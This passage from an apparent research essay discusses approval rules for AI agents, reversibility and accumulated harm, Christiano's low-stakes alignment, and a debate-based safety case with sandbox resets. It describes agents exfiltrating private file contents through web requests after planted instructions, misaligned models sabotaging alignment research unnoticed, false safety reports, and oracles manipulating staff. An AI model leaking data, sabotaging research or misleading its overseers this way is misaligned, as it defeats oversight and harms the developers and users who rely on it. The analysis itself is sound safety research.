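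The more serious limitation is that Anthropic had to judge each call separately. Suppose an agent reads a private file and then requests a web page whose address contains text from that file. Reading the file changes nothing, and requesting a page usually changes nothing, but together they send private text to whoever runs the website. Waghmare and Sufi examined recordings of 29 successful attacks in which somebody had planted instructions for an agent and the action responsible could be identified. A rule requiring approval before the agent changes anything would have paused 18 of them. A rule that also treats web requests as possible leaks once the agent has read data would have paused all 29. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the first.

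### Reversible steps that add up

The web request is one example of a wider problem with judging actions one at a time. Suppose a team keeps two copies of its results. Deleting either copy is reversible as long as the other exists, but deleting both is not. Anyone who checked each deletion separately, while both copies still existed, would approve both.

Grinsztajn and colleagues' definition of reversibility covers this case because it applies to an action in a particular state. Once one copy is gone, deleting the other is irreversible. Checking each command just before it runs would therefore catch the second deletion. Software that reviews an agent's commands can do this more easily than a researcher who approves a whole run at the start.

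Reversibility is harder to use as the line when no single step is the irreversible one. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would take too many resources. Under the second condition, small reversible changes can add up to an irreversible one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a laboratory's code, and each would take an hour to undo. A team can easily spare one hour but probably not 1,000, and no particular change took the total past the limit. Early changes also become harder to undo as people build on them.

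Scoring a series of steps by its least reversible step can overstate the chance of undoing the whole series. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being undone, the series scores 0.9. But if the failures are independent, the chance of undoing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses a definition that takes accumulation into account. Christiano (2021), in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, because they can retrain the system before the damage mounts up. The quantity that has to stay small is:

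damage before retraining = most that one decision can cost × number of decisions before retraining takes effect

If each decision can do at most 0.1 units of harm and a team retrains after every 1,000 decisions, at most 100 units are at risk between retrainings. If an agent makes 20 times as many decisions a day as an oracle's user, and both systems are retrained weekly, the agent puts 20 times as much at risk. This is a reason to be more careful with agents, but the difference is one of degree, and a laboratory could remove it by retraining the agent more often or lowering the stakes of each decision.

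Christiano thinks an AI can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI is doing, things can still go wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces". People could reverse each piece, but they have no reason to, because none looks like a mistake.

### Harm that nobody notices

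The ability to undo harm is useless if nobody knows the harm has happened. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic warns that misaligned models doing alignment research could sabotage it in ways that people "fail to notice or unwind". In the research run example, the loss from unnoticed harm was the full 100, however good the backups were.

The risk also grows with the number of runs. A 5% chance of harm and a 10% chance of missing it make a 0.5% chance of unnoticed harm per run, which sounds tolerable. Over 150 independent runs, however, the chance that it happens at least once is:

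1 − 0.995^150 ≈ 0.53

Shaik and Venkataraman apply the same arithmetic to robots that learn without anyone to reset them. If every step carries at least a fixed risk of an irrecoverable mistake, the robot will almost certainly make one eventually. In one of their simulations, a robot arm moved objects around a table. As the targets got closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When the simulator reset the table after each attempt, the share stayed at zero.

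Those resets worked without anyone having to notice a fallen object, so they are an exception to the rule that undoing requires noticing. A laboratory that wipes its sandbox after every run also removes damage that nobody has detected. In the earlier example, if all the harm stayed inside the sandbox and each bad run meant a loss of only 2, the run would be worth 9.4 without any monitoring.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on reversibility. It outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system slightly more capable than people could safely do research inside an AI company. One copy of the system is an oracle that discusses research ideas with the staff and can't run any code. Another is an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. The staff send it a question, and it can use the machines in any way for a fixed period,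 such as 12 hours. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the staff reset the datacentre.

The two copies have different safeguards. Resetting the datacentre limits what the agent can build up from one run to the next, but it can't undo any influence the oracle has had on the staff who talk to it. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the company to log those conversations and watch them for signs of manipulation. In this plan, the effects of the copy that executes commands are easier to reverse than those of the copy that only answers questions.

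Resetting the datacentre after a run removes everything except the agent's paper, which is an answer. The paper can mislead its readers, either because the agent intends it to or because the agent is itself mistaken, and the reset deletes evidence that might have exposed the error. The company could keep a full record of the run elsewhere, but someone would have to read it. A perfect sandbox therefore makes an agent very similar to an oracle that has run many private experiments, and the remaining dangers are those of an AI that only answers questions.

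In alignment research, the worst of these is a false conclusion that a system is safe. Suppose an agent reports that its training has made a model honest, when the model has only learned to contradict the last sentence of each conversation. The experiment was completely reversible, since the staff deleted every file it produced. But the company believes the report, and weeks later a person there publishes the model. Thousands of people download it, so the release can't be reversed.

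Buhl and colleagues aim to prevent research sabotage of this kind, including false results. They train the system through debates, in which one copy looks for flaws in another's claims. They accept that it will still make some mistakes, so their argument requires a setting where a few errors are tolerable, which is Christiano's condition of low stakes. They think research inside an AI company could meet that condition, partly because both copies have limited ways to influence the world. That seems reasonable for a question about how to store data efficiently, where a wrong answer wastes some computing time. It is much less convincing for a report used to decide whether to release a powerful model, because one mistake there could do more harm than all the mistakes in ordinary experiments combined. Bowkis and colleagues have the same worry about learning from errors after a release.

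A company can make some of these later decisions more reversible. If it runs the model only on its own computers, it can switch the model off when it discovers the error, although it can't undo what the model has already told people or done for them. It can also begin with a few hundred users and wait for problems to appear, which Arrow and Fisher's reasoning would favour if a few hundred users would reveal the problems. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it can do neither. The company would have the same options if an oracle had proposed the flawed training and a researcher had carried it out by hand.
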